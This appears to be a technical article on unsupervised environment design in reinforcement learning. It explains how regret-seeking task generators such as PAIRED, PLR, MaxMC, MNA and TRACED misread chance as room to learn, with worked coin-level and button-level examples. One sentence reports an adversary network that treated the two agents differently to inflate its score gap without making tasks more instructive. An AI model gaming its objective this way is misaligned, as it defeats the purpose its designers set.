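# How randomness misleads task generators that seek regret

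## Choosing training tasks by regret (2020)

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. An agent trained in one fixed environment tends to do badly when small details change, so researchers usually train it on many variations. In unsupervised environment design, an automatic process chooses these variations and adjusts them as the agent improves. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named the problem and proposed choosing tasks by regret, the gap between the agent's result on a task and the best possible result. A large gap can mean that the agent has room to improve, but when results depend on chance or on facts the agent cannot observe, the gap can also be large on tasks where the agent has nothing left to learn.

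### The vocabulary, in a maze

A maze from that paper illustrates most of the terms. The grid has 15 by 15 tiles with an outer ring of wall, leaving 169 tiles for the start, the goal and the obstacles. One complete arrangement of these is a *level*. Their positions are the environment's free parameters, and a setting of those parameters, written θ, fixes the level. The agent in training is the *student*. The process that builds or selects the student's levels is the *generator*, which papers also call the teacher or the adversary.

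The student observes only a five-by-five patch of tiles and the direction it faces. It can no longer see a dead end it left ten steps ago, so it has to act on its *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. A *policy*, written π, assigns a probability to each action after each history. For example, if the way ahead is blocked and the student has already found a dead end on the right, the policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to turning left.

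The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the time step and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 (0.995 in these mazes). The student receives a single reward, at the goal, of 1 − 0.9M/N, where M is the step at which it arrives and N is the step limit. A student that arrives at step 50 of 250 receives 0.82, which discounting reduces to a return of about 0.64.

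The *value function* V gives the return to expect from some point onwards under the current policy. It is high two steps from a visible goal and low at the entrance to a maze that the student rarely solves. In practice a neural network estimates it. The *temporal-difference error* measures how much a single step changes that forecast. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write it as

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

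where rₜ is the reward at step t and sₜ the state. Suppose the student stands in a corridor where V is 0.3, then rounds a corner and the goal comes into view, where V is 0.8. It has earned nothing yet, so the error is 0.995 × 0.8 − 0.3, or about 0.5: the step went better than the forecast.

Formally, the family of mazes is an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩. A is the set of actions, O the set of observations, Θ the set of settings, and S the set of states, each of which is the full truth about the maze at one moment. The transition function T takes a state, an action and a setting θ, and returns a probability distribution over next states. I maps each state to what the student observes, and R gives the reward. Θ makes the process "underspecified", and fixing one θ leaves an ordinary decision problem, which is a level. In the original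 definition, θ may change at every time step, for example when a generator pushes on a robot's joints.

The expected return of a policy on a level is

U(π, θ) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ],

and the expectation runs over both the chance in the environment and the policy's own random choices, as *TRACED* (2025) makes explicit. Regret follows directly:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π_θ, θ) − U(π, θ),

where π_θ is the best policy for level θ. "Best" here means best for that level alone. If the goal happens to lie to the left, π_θ goes left at once, even when nothing the student can observe gives the position away. Much of the later trouble starts with this detail.

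### Three ways to generate levels

The oldest method, *domain randomisation*, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution without taking the student into account. It needs no training of its own, but random draws rarely produce structure. For example, blocks scattered uniformly over a grid leave an open field with obstacles and hardly ever form a corridor.

A *minimax adversary* instead looks for levels that make the student's return as low as possible. The surest way to do that is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues also observed the effect outside mazes, on a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper. The adversary applied torques to the robot's joints, and over 300 iterations they raised its maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's own to the full amount. Once the adversary had full strength, the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

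A *regret maximiser* gains nothing by building such levels. If no policy can reach the goal, the best policy and the student both earn nothing, so the difference between them is zero. An easy level that the student has mastered also scores about zero. This leaves levels that some policy can solve but the student cannot, or solves badly. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) writes the three methods as three scores for a level. Dennis and colleagues match each method with a classical rule for decisions under ignorance, which are decisions made without known probabilities.

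| Generator | Score of level θ | Decision rule | Score of an unsolvable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | a constant | insufficient reason (Laplace) | same as any other |
| Minimax adversary | −U(π, θ) | maximin (Wald) | the highest |
| Regret maximiser | U(π_θ, θ) − U(π, θ) | minimax regret (Savage) | zero |

Domain randomisation and minimax regret can disagree about which policy is best. One of the paper's examples has five levels, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. If levels are drawn uniformly, these five policies average 80, so domain randomisation favours one of them. Minimax regret picks the first policy, because its largest regret is 25 and theirs is 100. Dennis and colleagues count this in favour of minimax regret. But minimax regret ignores how often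 each level occurs, so someone who knew that the five levels were equally common, and cared about the average score, would want one of the other five policies.

A student that lowers regret and a generator that raises it are playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let Λ be the generator's distribution over levels and G(π, Λ) the student's average regret under it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair (π₀, Λ₀) from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone:

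G(π₀, Λ) ≤ G(π₀, Λ₀) ≤ G(π, Λ₀) for every π and every Λ.

At such a point the student follows a *minimax regret policy*, one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

π₀ ∈ argmin over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ].

### PAIRED

Computing regret requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has. The 2020 paper's algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second learning agent in place of that policy. It trains three networks together: the *protagonist*, which is the student; the *antagonist*, which is the second agent; and the *adversary*, which is the generator.

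1. The adversary builds a level. In the mazes it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist play several episodes in that same level, separately.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's and treats the difference as regret, with an estimator that works from those few episodes.
4. A reinforcement-learning update moves the adversary and the antagonist towards a larger difference, and the protagonist towards a smaller one.

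The maze gives more reward for a quick arrival, so the antagonist scores highest on short, simple levels. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the difference between its reward and the antagonist's shrinks, and the adversary has to find a harder one. This produces a curriculum without anyone designing it.

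Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist are jointly playing their best response, then the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. They acknowledge that learning with several agents may never reach such an equilibrium. The required alliance between adversary and antagonist may also lead the adversary to favour the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which the adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart and applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist, which widened the score gap without making the task more instructive. In the published hopper experiments, both agents receive the same torques, so the adversary cannot favour the antagonist in this way.

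The maze results were good for their time. On two hand-built mazes that no method had trained on, PAIRED's student reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. A student trained with minimax reached it in 10% and 0%, and one trained with domain randomisation never reached it. Each figure comes from fifty trials, ten for each of five training runs.

An appendix may contain the first remark on noise in this line of work. The experimenters compared agents that learned from regret with agents that learned from the plain maze reward, while the adversary maximised regret in both versions. The plain reward led to more complex behaviour. They guessed that regret is "very noisy" because each agent's score then depends on the luck of another agent that it cannot observe.

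Researchers now use PAIRED mainly as a point of comparison, but they still use its objective. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that generators trained by reinforcement learning still tend to perform worse than methods that store and replay levels, such as Robust Prioritized Level Replay, which trains only on stored levels with high estimated regret. They keep PAIRED's objective, a minimum over policies of the maximum regret over levels, and change only how to estimate regret and how to build the level. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, extend the objective to pairs of a level and an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs in their tests are impossible because the instruction calls for an object that the level lacks. Agents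 trained with domain randomisation solved almost none of the problems in their evaluation, and those trained with regret-based generators did far better. Yuan and colleagues object that regret measures what a student could learn in theory, so choosing levels by regret often selects ones beyond what the student can learn at its present stage.

### The premise behind the guarantee

The main argument for minimax regret is the paper's Theorem 1, which gives conditions under which a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Let all success rewards lie between s₁ and s₂ and all failure rewards between f₁ and f₂, with f₂ below s₁. The theorem needs the gap between the classes to be wider than either class:

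s₂ − s₁ < s₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₁ < s₁ − f₂.

It also needs a single policy that succeeds on every level where any policy can.

The proof uses the gap C = s₁ − f₂. The all-succeeding policy and the best policy both have returns in the success range on a solvable level and in the failure range on an unsolvable one, so their returns differ by less than C on every level. The all-succeeding policy's largest regret is therefore below C, and a minimax regret policy must do at least as well. A policy that fails on even one solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so no minimax regret policy fails on a solvable level.

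The reward conditions are stricter than they look, and the paper's own maze reward breaks the first one. A success can earn anything from 0.1 to nearly 1, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A designer can fix that by changing the reward. The premise about the single policy is harder to fix because it concerns what the student can observe. It is also easy to overlook. Mead and colleagues mention only the reward conditions when they restate the guarantee that the student at equilibrium can solve all solvable levels.

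The premise is plausible in an ordinary maze. The student cannot see the goal at first, but a wrong turn only adds steps, and with enough time one good search policy can find every reachable goal. The premise fails if the student cannot turn back. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student, with the goal in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong arm −1.

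Each level is easy to solve, but no policy solves both. A student that goes left with probability p has a regret of 2(1 − p) when the goal is on the left and 2p when it is on the right. The larger of the two is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 1. This is the minimax regret policy, and it fails half the time on levels that can be solved. Theorem 1 is still true but does not apply here. No policy can reduce the worst-case regret below 1, and later papers call this remaining regret irreducible regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) allows for the same possibility and compares the student with the best policy available under the student's limited view.

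### Chance, hidden facts and short trials

A student's results on a level can look random for three reasons, which affect regret differently. The T-maze can illustrate all three with a student that picks an arm at random, winning 1 half the time and losing 1 the other half.

Suppose first that a coin flip decides which arm gives the reward only after the student has entered one. This randomness comes after the action and is part of the transition function T. The best policy for the level is subject to the same coin flip, so it also averages zero. Regret is therefore zero, and a generator that could compute it exactly would not favor the level.

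If the coin is instead flipped before the episode begins and the outcome is part of θ, the outcome is fixed in advance but hidden from the student. The best policy for that particular level goes straight to the correct arm and earns 1. The student still averages zero, so its regret is 1. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of hidden fact with a self-driving car on a road that may have ice on it. Each stretch is icy or not before the car arrives, and the driver usually cannot tell.

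Yet the student observes the same things and faces the same odds in both versions. Regret differs only because the designer put the coin in T in one version and in Θ in the other.

Judging a level on few episodes causes a separate error in the *estimated regret*, the score that a generator computes in place of the true regret. In the version with the late coin, the true regret is zero. But if the student and a stand-in for the best policy each play one episode, the student loses and the stand-in wins in a quarter of cases, which gives a measured gap of 2 purely by chance.

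Statisticians describe distinctions of this kind with the terms *aleatoric* and *epistemic uncertainty*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and more information of the kind available can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the second question.

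Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting, since giving the learner an extra measurement may remove uncertainty that was aleatoric. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes this point with a proof. In Young's construction, a hidden bit determines the labels in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated coin tosses. No amount of this data gives information about the bit, while a single observation from the first region reveals it. The hidden goal in the T-maze is similar, except that its position can change with every episode. More episodes would not show the student where the goal is in the current one, but letting the student see into one arm would.

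Jiang and colleagues define "aleatoric" for environment design relative to the student's history. An *aleatoric parameter* is a feature of the level that can't be determined from the history so far, either because the environment is truly random or because finding out would take too much effort. The unseen ice is aleatoric until the wheels slip and the student observes it.

The error from short trials is epistemic uncertainty on the generator's part, not the student's, and more episodes reduce it. If a student wins or loses 1 with equal probability, its average return after n episodes has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.5 after four episodes and 0.1 after a hundred. But generators must score many levels, and running a hundred episodes on each takes a lot of computation, so they use only a few. Samvelyan (2024) warns in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that a generator that misestimates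 regret can overemphasise tasks on which the agent did badly only because of randomness.

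## Why chance raises estimated regret (from 2020)

The error from short trials shrinks as the student plays more episodes. Chance also causes an error in estimated regret that does not shrink with more play, and in some scores it grows.

Two small levels show the difference. In the *coin level*, the student makes one decision, and then a new flip of a fair coin pays 1 or 0 regardless of the decision. Every policy averages 0.5, so the true regret is 0, as with the late coin in the T-maze. In the *button level*, the student presses one of ten buttons. The green button always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, but the student has not learned this yet and presses at random. It averages 0.1 and the best policy averages 1, so the true regret is 0.9.

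A good score would rank the button level far above the coin level. None of the papers works out these two cases, so the figures for them below are new calculations from the published formulas. They leave out discounting and, unless stated otherwise, assume the student has a perfect value function, so V is 0.5 before the coin falls and 0.1 before the student presses a button.

### The luckiest of several episodes

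PAIRED's estimate is the antagonist's best result over its episodes in a level minus the protagonist's average:

Estimated regret = max over i of U(τᴬᵢ) − mean over j of U(τᴾⱼ),

where τ is the record of one episode, A marks the antagonist and P the protagonist. On the coin level, an antagonist with k episodes wins at least once with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The protagonist averages 0.5, so the expected estimate is 0.5 − 2⁻ᵏ. That is 0 for one episode, 0.25 for two, 0.4375 for four and 0.499 for ten. The true answer is 0 throughout, so extra episodes make this estimate worse.

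Dennis and colleagues report that this way of estimating regret "reduces noise in the reward", but they give no figures. Whether taking the maximum helps depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose the antagonist on the button level has learned that green gives the reward but still presses a wrong button half the time because it is exploring. Its average of 0.5 understates the reward a good policy can get. Its best result in four episodes averages 0.94, close to the correct value of 1, because the maximum filters out the antagonist's mistakes. On the coin level there are no mistakes to filter out, so taking the maximum makes lucky results look like skill.

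Even the reduction in noise from using the maximum is small on the coin level. If the generator subtracted one average from the other, the expected estimate would be exactly 0. With four episodes for each agent, the standard deviation of that estimate would be 0.354, against 0.348 with the maximum. With two episodes, the maximum gives the noisier estimate. With ten, it cuts the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.16, but the expected estimate is then 0.499.

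The same paper describes a second way to try to stabilize the signal, which is to replace every negative estimate with zero. The best settings for PAIRED in the maze experiments included this step. On the coin level it adds to the bias, because it keeps the estimates where the antagonist was luckier and zeroes those where the protagonist was. With four episodes each, the expected estimate rises from 0.44 to 0.47. With one episode each, where the plain estimate is correct on average, it rises from 0 to 0.25.

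Another variant had no fixed antagonist. Each of K agents plays the level once, and the generator subtracts the average result from the best one. For the coin, this difference again averages 0.5 − 2⁻ᴷ. Agents trained this way did worse in the mazes than those trained with the original method. Dennis and colleagues attributed this to the loss of the alliance between adversary and antagonist, but did not test whether luck contributed.

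The button level's rank depends on the antagonist's skill. An antagonist that always presses green gives an estimate of 0.9, well above the coin level's. One that guesses like the student finds green at least once in four episodes only 34% of the time, so the estimate drops to 0.24. The button level ranks above the coin level only if the antagonist succeeds in at least about 18% of its episodes. Weak antagonists are a practical concern. Mead and colleagues trained agents on mazes where a locked door can block the way to the goal, and PAIRED's students did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. They attribute this to the antagonist, which probably fails at the same unfamiliar obstacles as the student because both train on the same levels.

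### Surprise as a sign of something to learn

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses no second agent. Its algorithm, PLR, keeps a list of the levels that the student has played, scores each one from the latest episode on it, and replays high-scoring levels more often. The score measures how far the student's results differ from its own predictions, on the assumption that a large difference means the student still has something to learn. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) had already used the temporal-difference error δ to choose which individual steps an agent should learn from again, but warned that the error "can be a poor estimate in some circumstances".

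PLR first combines the errors from step t onwards into a quantity called the generalised advantage estimate:

Âₜ = Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later errors count. At λ = 0 only the next step matters. At λ = 1 the sum equals the return that the student actually got from step t onwards minus the return it expected. The level's score is the average size of this quantity over the T steps of the episode, also called the *absolute value loss*:

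Score = (1/T) Σₜ |Âₜ|.

The score for a level with one decision has only one term, |r − V|. On the coin level, the error is +0.5 after a win and −0.5 after a loss, so the score is always 0.5. On the button level, the score is 0.9 in one episode out of ten and 0.1 in the other nine, which averages 0.18. The coin level therefore scores almost three times as high as the button level, even though only the button level has something to learn.

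Jiang and colleagues use absolute values partly so that errors with opposite signs do not cancel out. On the coin level, the errors should cancel out. But using signed errors would not solve the problem in general, because with a perfect value function they average zero on the button level too, so the score would be no better for distinguishing the two levels.

The paper justifies the score by how errors change as a student learns. On a level far beyond its ability, the student keeps failing and soon predicts the failure correctly. On a level at the edge of its ability, its results vary and its errors are large until it can solve the level consistently, after which the errors fade. The coin level looks like a level at the edge of the student's ability, but its errors never fade. The paper also requires any score to fall eventually as the student revisits a level, because otherwise replay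 can collapse onto a few levels. The coin level breaks this condition, since its hundredth score is as high as its first.

How much this matters depends on how PLR turns scores into choices. It orders the levels by score and replays them according to

P(level i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (staleness share of i).

The staleness share is proportional to the number of episodes since the student last played the level, and ρ sets its weight. The temperature β controls how strongly the choice favours the top ranks. With 8,000 stored levels and β = 1, the settings Mead and colleagues use, the top level receives about 10% of the probability that depends on score. At β = 0.3 it would receive about 87%. The staleness term corrects outdated scores, but it cannot lower the coin level's rank, because that level's fresh score is just as high.

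PLR, which uses these scores, improved generalisation in 10 of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. PLR needs only an identifier, such as a random seed, that can recreate a level. If the seed also fixes later coin flips, they become part of θ and repeat on every replay. One of the paper's examples of this is the card game Hanabi, where each order of the deck counts as a level.

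### Robust PLR

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, rebuilt PLR as a method that seeks regret. They warn that the absolute value loss can, over long training, favour policies with highly variable results, so they offer two other scores. They also stop the student from learning on levels that the generator has just drawn. The resulting algorithm, Robust PLR, repeats these steps:

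1. Decide at random, with a fixed probability, whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. For a new level, let a random generator build it and let the student play it, but do not update the student's policy.
3. For a replay, choose a level from the buffer with PLR's replay probabilities, let the student play it, and update the policy from that episode.
4. In both cases, score the level from the episode just played and update the buffer, which keeps the K highest-scoring levels.

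Step 2 deliberately discards training data because of a theorem about a student with two teachers. One teacher maximises regret and is used with probability p, and the other draws levels at random. At a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret can exceed the smallest achievable value by up to 2(B₊ − B₋)(1 − p), where B₊ and B₋ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the episodes are replays, this margin is 1, which is already the largest possible regret, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If the student doesn't learn from random levels, the margin disappears and the equilibrium policy is a minimax regret policy.

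But this result assumes that the first teacher maximises true regret, while the algorithm uses a score that only estimates it. If the random generator produces coin levels and they score highly, they fill the buffer even though their regret is 0. Robust PLR is more vulnerable to this than the original algorithm, because its student is updated only on levels from the buffer. Updates from the coin level average out to zero, since no decision does better than any other, so the effect is mainly wasted training.

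### Positive value loss and MaxMC

The *positive value loss* keeps the forecast errors in which the student did better than expected and sets the others to zero:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Âₜ, 0).

This estimate compares what the student achieved in a good episode with what it predicted. Jiang and colleagues call it highly biased because its targets depend on the student's current policy, which may be far from the best. On the coin level, the estimate is 0.5 after a win and 0 after a loss, so it averages 0.25. On the button level, it is 0.9 in one episode out of ten, so it averages 0.09.

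In any level with one decision and a reward of 1 or 0, a student that wins with probability p has an expected positive value loss of p(1 − p) and an expected absolute value loss of 2p(1 − p). Both peak at p = ½, so the fair coin gets the highest score that such a level can have.

In longer episodes, the timing of the chance event also matters. One example is a 50-step corridor with λ set to 1 and a reward at the end that depends on a coin flip. If the flip happens at the last step, the forecast is off by 0.5 at every step before it, and the average score is still 0.25. If the student sees the flip at the first step, its later forecasts are exact and the average is only 0.005.

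*Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, replaces the forecast-based target with the highest return that the student has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

When rewards arrive throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues use R_max − V(s₀) instead. The target then no longer depends on the current policy, because a good episode stays on record even if the student later gets worse. On the coin level, MaxMC gives 0.5 once the student has won. On the button level it gives 0.9, which equals the true regret, so it correctly ranks the button level above the coin level.

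MaxMC gives the button level a positive score only after the student has found the green button. A student that presses buttons at random needs ten episodes on average to find it, while the first reward on the coin level comes after two on average. Averaged over all possible histories of four episodes, MaxMC gives 0.44 for the coin level and 0.24 for the button level. If the student does not improve, the button level's average score becomes higher than the coin level's in the ninth episode.

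The correct order also depends on the coin being fair. A lottery that gives a reward of 1 in one episode out of a hundred has a value of 0.01, so its MaxMC score after the first win is 0.99, higher than the button level's 0.9. MaxMC's error is largest when wins are rare. The lottery's positive value loss is only about 0.01.

The table gives expected scores. The entries for PAIRED use four episodes per agent.

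| Score | Coin level | Button level | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.9 | button |
| PAIRED, antagonist always presses green | 0.44 | 0.9 | button |
| PAIRED, antagonist guesses | 0.44 | 0.24 | coin |
| Absolute value loss | 0.5 | 0.18 | coin |
| Positive value loss | 0.25 | 0.09 | coin |
| MaxMC, after a first win | 0.5 | 0.9 | button |
| MaxMC, average after four episodes | 0.44 | 0.24 | coin |

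All of this holds even with a perfect value function. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that in a robot-navigation task these scores follow the student's success rate more than its regret, and they suspect that poor value estimates are the cause. Better estimates would help there but would not lower the coin's score.

### What more episodes can fix

Some of the errors in the table disappear with more play. MaxMC underrates the button level only until the student finds the green button. PAIRED underrates it only while the antagonist is unskilled or unlucky, and training or further episodes can fix both problems. The protagonist's average return also stabilizes.

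The coin's score does not fade with more episodes. A single episode gives a positive value loss of either 0 or 0.5, and the average over a hundred episodes typically lies within about 0.025 of 0.25, so the generator gets a precise estimate of something other than regret. MaxMC settles at 0.5 because the coin's reward cannot exceed 1. If rewards had no upper limit, it would never settle. For example, if returns vary around their mean with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the best of four episodes is on average about 1.0σ above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5σ. Further visits can then keep raising R_max but never lower it, which is the opposite of how a score should behave according to the PLR paper.

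Changing the formula would not necessarily solve the problem. A lottery that gives a reward of 1 in 10% of episodes, whatever the student does, produces the same pattern of returns as the button level. On both levels, the value function is 0.1, the absolute value loss is 0.18, the positive value loss is 0.09, and MaxMC is 0.9. Yet the regret is 0 on the lottery and 0.9 on the button level. No score that uses only the student's returns and forecasts can distinguish the two levels, even after a million episodes.

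A generator needs other information, such as whether results depend on the action taken or whether a different agent does better on average. PAIRED has a second agent, so it could compare the two agents' averages. If it used the antagonist's average instead of its maximum, the expected estimate would be 0 on the lottery and up to 0.9 on the button level. The estimate would be too low on hard levels while the antagonist still makes mistakes, but training can reduce that error.

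### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues object to both scores used with Robust PLR. The positive value loss is high where the student does better than expected, but on a hard level the student usually does worse. MaxMC depends on at least one high return, which is also unlikely on a hard level. Their replacement, *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), starts from a lower bound on regret.

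Suppose the student takes an action, earns r₀ and arrives in a state s₁ that is worth more than it expected. In a deterministic environment, some policy could repeat that action and then carry on as the student does, and it would be certain to earn r₀ + γV(s₁). The best policy must earn at least as much. The same holds for every later step of the episode, which gives

U(π_θ, θ) ≥ V_max = max over n of [ Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ γᵏrₖ + γⁿV(sₙ) ],

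and therefore Regret ≥ V_max − V(s₀).

The argument assumes that repeating a decision repeats its outcome, which is false for the coin. After a win, V_max is 1 and the bound puts the regret at 0.5 or more, but a policy that repeats the winning decision gets a new coin flip and averages 0.5. After a loss, V_max stays at 0.5 and the bound is 0, so the bound averages 0.25 over wins and losses for a level with no regret. More episodes do not help, because any luck that lifts a forecast during an episode raises the maximum, and bad luck cannot lower it below V(s₀). Mead and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and their formal definition has a transition function that returns a single next state rather than a distribution.

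They do discuss another way for the bound to fail: a learned value function may overestimate some state. To limit this, they look ahead only n steps at a time. They also compare the maximum with what the student actually got over those n steps, instead of with its forecast:

Ĝₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = V_maxⁿ(sₜ) − [ Σₖ₌ₜᵗ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ γᵏ⁻ᵗrₖ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) ].

The final score is the sum of these terms over n, weighted by (1 − λ)λⁿ and averaged over the episode. It is zero if the student has never solved the level.

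On the coin level, this version of the score is positive after losses instead of wins. The student expected 0.5 and got 0, and the difference counts as regret. Once the student has won at least once, so that the rule about unsolved levels no longer applies, the expected score is 0.25λ. The button level scores 0.09λ, so the coin level again ranks higher. This resembles the positive value loss because, with a perfect value function, gains and losses relative to the forecast balance out. In a level with one decision, the negative part therefore has the same average as the positive part.

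The two scores diverge when the forecast is wrong, the case MNA was made for. Suppose the button level is new and resembles levels that the student solves half the time, so that V is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The positive value loss drops to 0.05, because the student rarely beats such a high forecast, while MNA rises to 0.45λ, well above its value for the coin. MNA can therefore pick out an unfamiliar hard level where positive value loss cannot, but only until the value function becomes accurate. If the student still presses at random by then, MNA for the button level falls to 0.09λ.

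The experiments fit this account. Mead and colleagues tested students on mazes with a locked door between the start and the goal. Replay solved 3% of these with the positive value loss, 29% with MaxMC and 84% with MNA, while domain randomisation solved 52%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, MNA did no better than MaxMC. With plain replay, both solved 36% of the test puzzles. With ACCEL, which also makes small changes to stored levels, MaxMC solved 51% and MNA 21%. Mead and colleagues suggest that most solvable random Sokoban levels are already hard, so a score that favours difficult levels adds little. In all of these domains, the same actions in a given level always lead to the same result, so the experiments do not test the score under chance.

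### Adding the error of a world model

*TRACED* keeps the positive value loss and adds a second term. Its starting point is a breakdown of the regret of a single action into three parts: an error in the estimated value of the current state, the immediate reward given up by not taking the best action, and a gap in the value of what follows. The positive value loss covers only the first part. The gap in future value depends partly on how well the student's situation can be predicted, so the method trains a separate network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The average prediction error over an episode is the *average transition-prediction loss*, or ATPL:

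Estimated regret = PVL + α · ATPL, with ATPL = (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁),

where ŝ is the predicted state, s the one that occurred, and ℓ the size of the error. The method also gives levels credit if training on them is followed by falling scores elsewhere, but that addition uses the same estimate of regret.

Random transitions keep the new term high because the network outputs one predicted state rather than a probability for each possible state. Suppose a win on the coin level shows the student a 1 and a loss shows a 0. With the absolute error that TRACED uses in mazes, every prediction between 0 and 1 leaves an average error of 0.5. With the squared error that it uses for a walking robot, the best prediction is 0.5, which leaves an average error of 0.25. Training can't lower either error. On the button level, the network receives the action as an input and can learn to predict the outcome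 perfectly, so its error falls to zero.

With the absolute error and α = 1, the coin level's score rises from 0.25 to 0.75, while the button level's stays at 0.09. The size of the increase depends on how many parts of the observation the coin changes. If the coin affects the reward but nothing the student sees, the term adds nothing.

The paper lists a related limitation, which is that in environments with highly random transitions, the prediction error "can become noisy" and make the estimate less faithful. The coin example suggests that the added error is also biased upwards, so averaging over more episodes does not remove it.

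An appendix gives a proof that adding the term improves the estimate, but the proof has a gap when outcomes are random. It shows that errors in the predicted dynamics distort the future value by at most a constant times ATPL, then subtracts α · ATPL from this upper limit as if the distortion always reached it. The distortion can be zero while ATPL is large. On the coin level with squared error, the prediction is 0.5, which never matches the state that occurs. If value rises linearly between the two outcomes, this prediction still has the correct average value, so the extra term only adds error. The proof also assumes that the distance between two states is at most a fixed multiple of the loss. This fails for squared error on continuous states, because as two states get closer, their squared difference shrinks faster than the distance between them.

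The prediction error term helped in the paper's maze experiments, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The full method solved 70% of the test mazes. Without the term, it solved 60% in one set of runs and 40% in another. Raising α from 1 to 100 reduced the full method's success rate to 7%, so the term can ruin a curriculum when it dominates the score.

Neither the maze experiments nor the walking robot experiments test how random transitions affect the score. The closest test is a task in which several robots navigate at once, because each robot's next observation also depends on the others' actions. TRACED outperformed Robust PLR on this task and roughly matched a method that selects levels by success rate. The comparison used three training runs, each about a fifth as long as in the original benchmark, and did not vary the amount of chance.

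## How a curriculum teaches the student false odds (2022)

A generator that could compute regret exactly would no longer treat luck as room to improve, but it could still mislead the student. Selecting levels changes how often the student meets each kind, and the best decision can depend on how common each kind is. For example, a driver who practises mostly on icy roads does well to drive slowly everywhere, but this mostly wastes time if ice is rare at deployment.

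Jiang and colleagues named this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift* in 2022. This is the difference between the distribution of levels in training and the *ground-truth distribution*, which is how often each setting of the environment occurs at deployment. Any selective curriculum causes some shift, but most of it does no harm. They call a shift problematic if, after some history, the best policy under the training distribution differs from the best policy under the ground-truth distribution.

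### When the odds matter

Let h be the student's history so far, P_true(θ) the ground-truth probability of setting θ, and P_train(θ) its probability in training. The student does not know θ, so the value of continuing with policy π is an average over all the settings that could have produced h:

V_true(π | h) = Σθ P_true(θ | h) · V(π | h, θ).

Here V(π | h, θ) is the return to expect from this point on if the setting is θ. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

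P_true(θ | h) = P_true(θ) · P(h | θ) / Σθ′ P_true(θ′) · P(h | θ′).

P(h | θ) is the probability of observing h on level θ. It includes the student's own choices of action, but these depend only on the history, so they add the same factor for every θ and cancel out. Putting the two formulas together gives

V_true(π | h) = Σθ P_true(θ) · P(h | θ) · V(π | h, θ) / Σθ P_true(θ) · P(h | θ).

Training replaces P_true(θ) with P_train(θ) and leaves everything else in the formula as it was.

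Suppose only one setting θ* could have produced the history h. Then P(h | θ) is zero for every other θ, and each sum has a single term left. The factor P_true(θ*) · P(h | θ*) cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving V(π | h, θ*). The same happens with P_train, so the two values are equal for every policy and the shift does not change the best decision.

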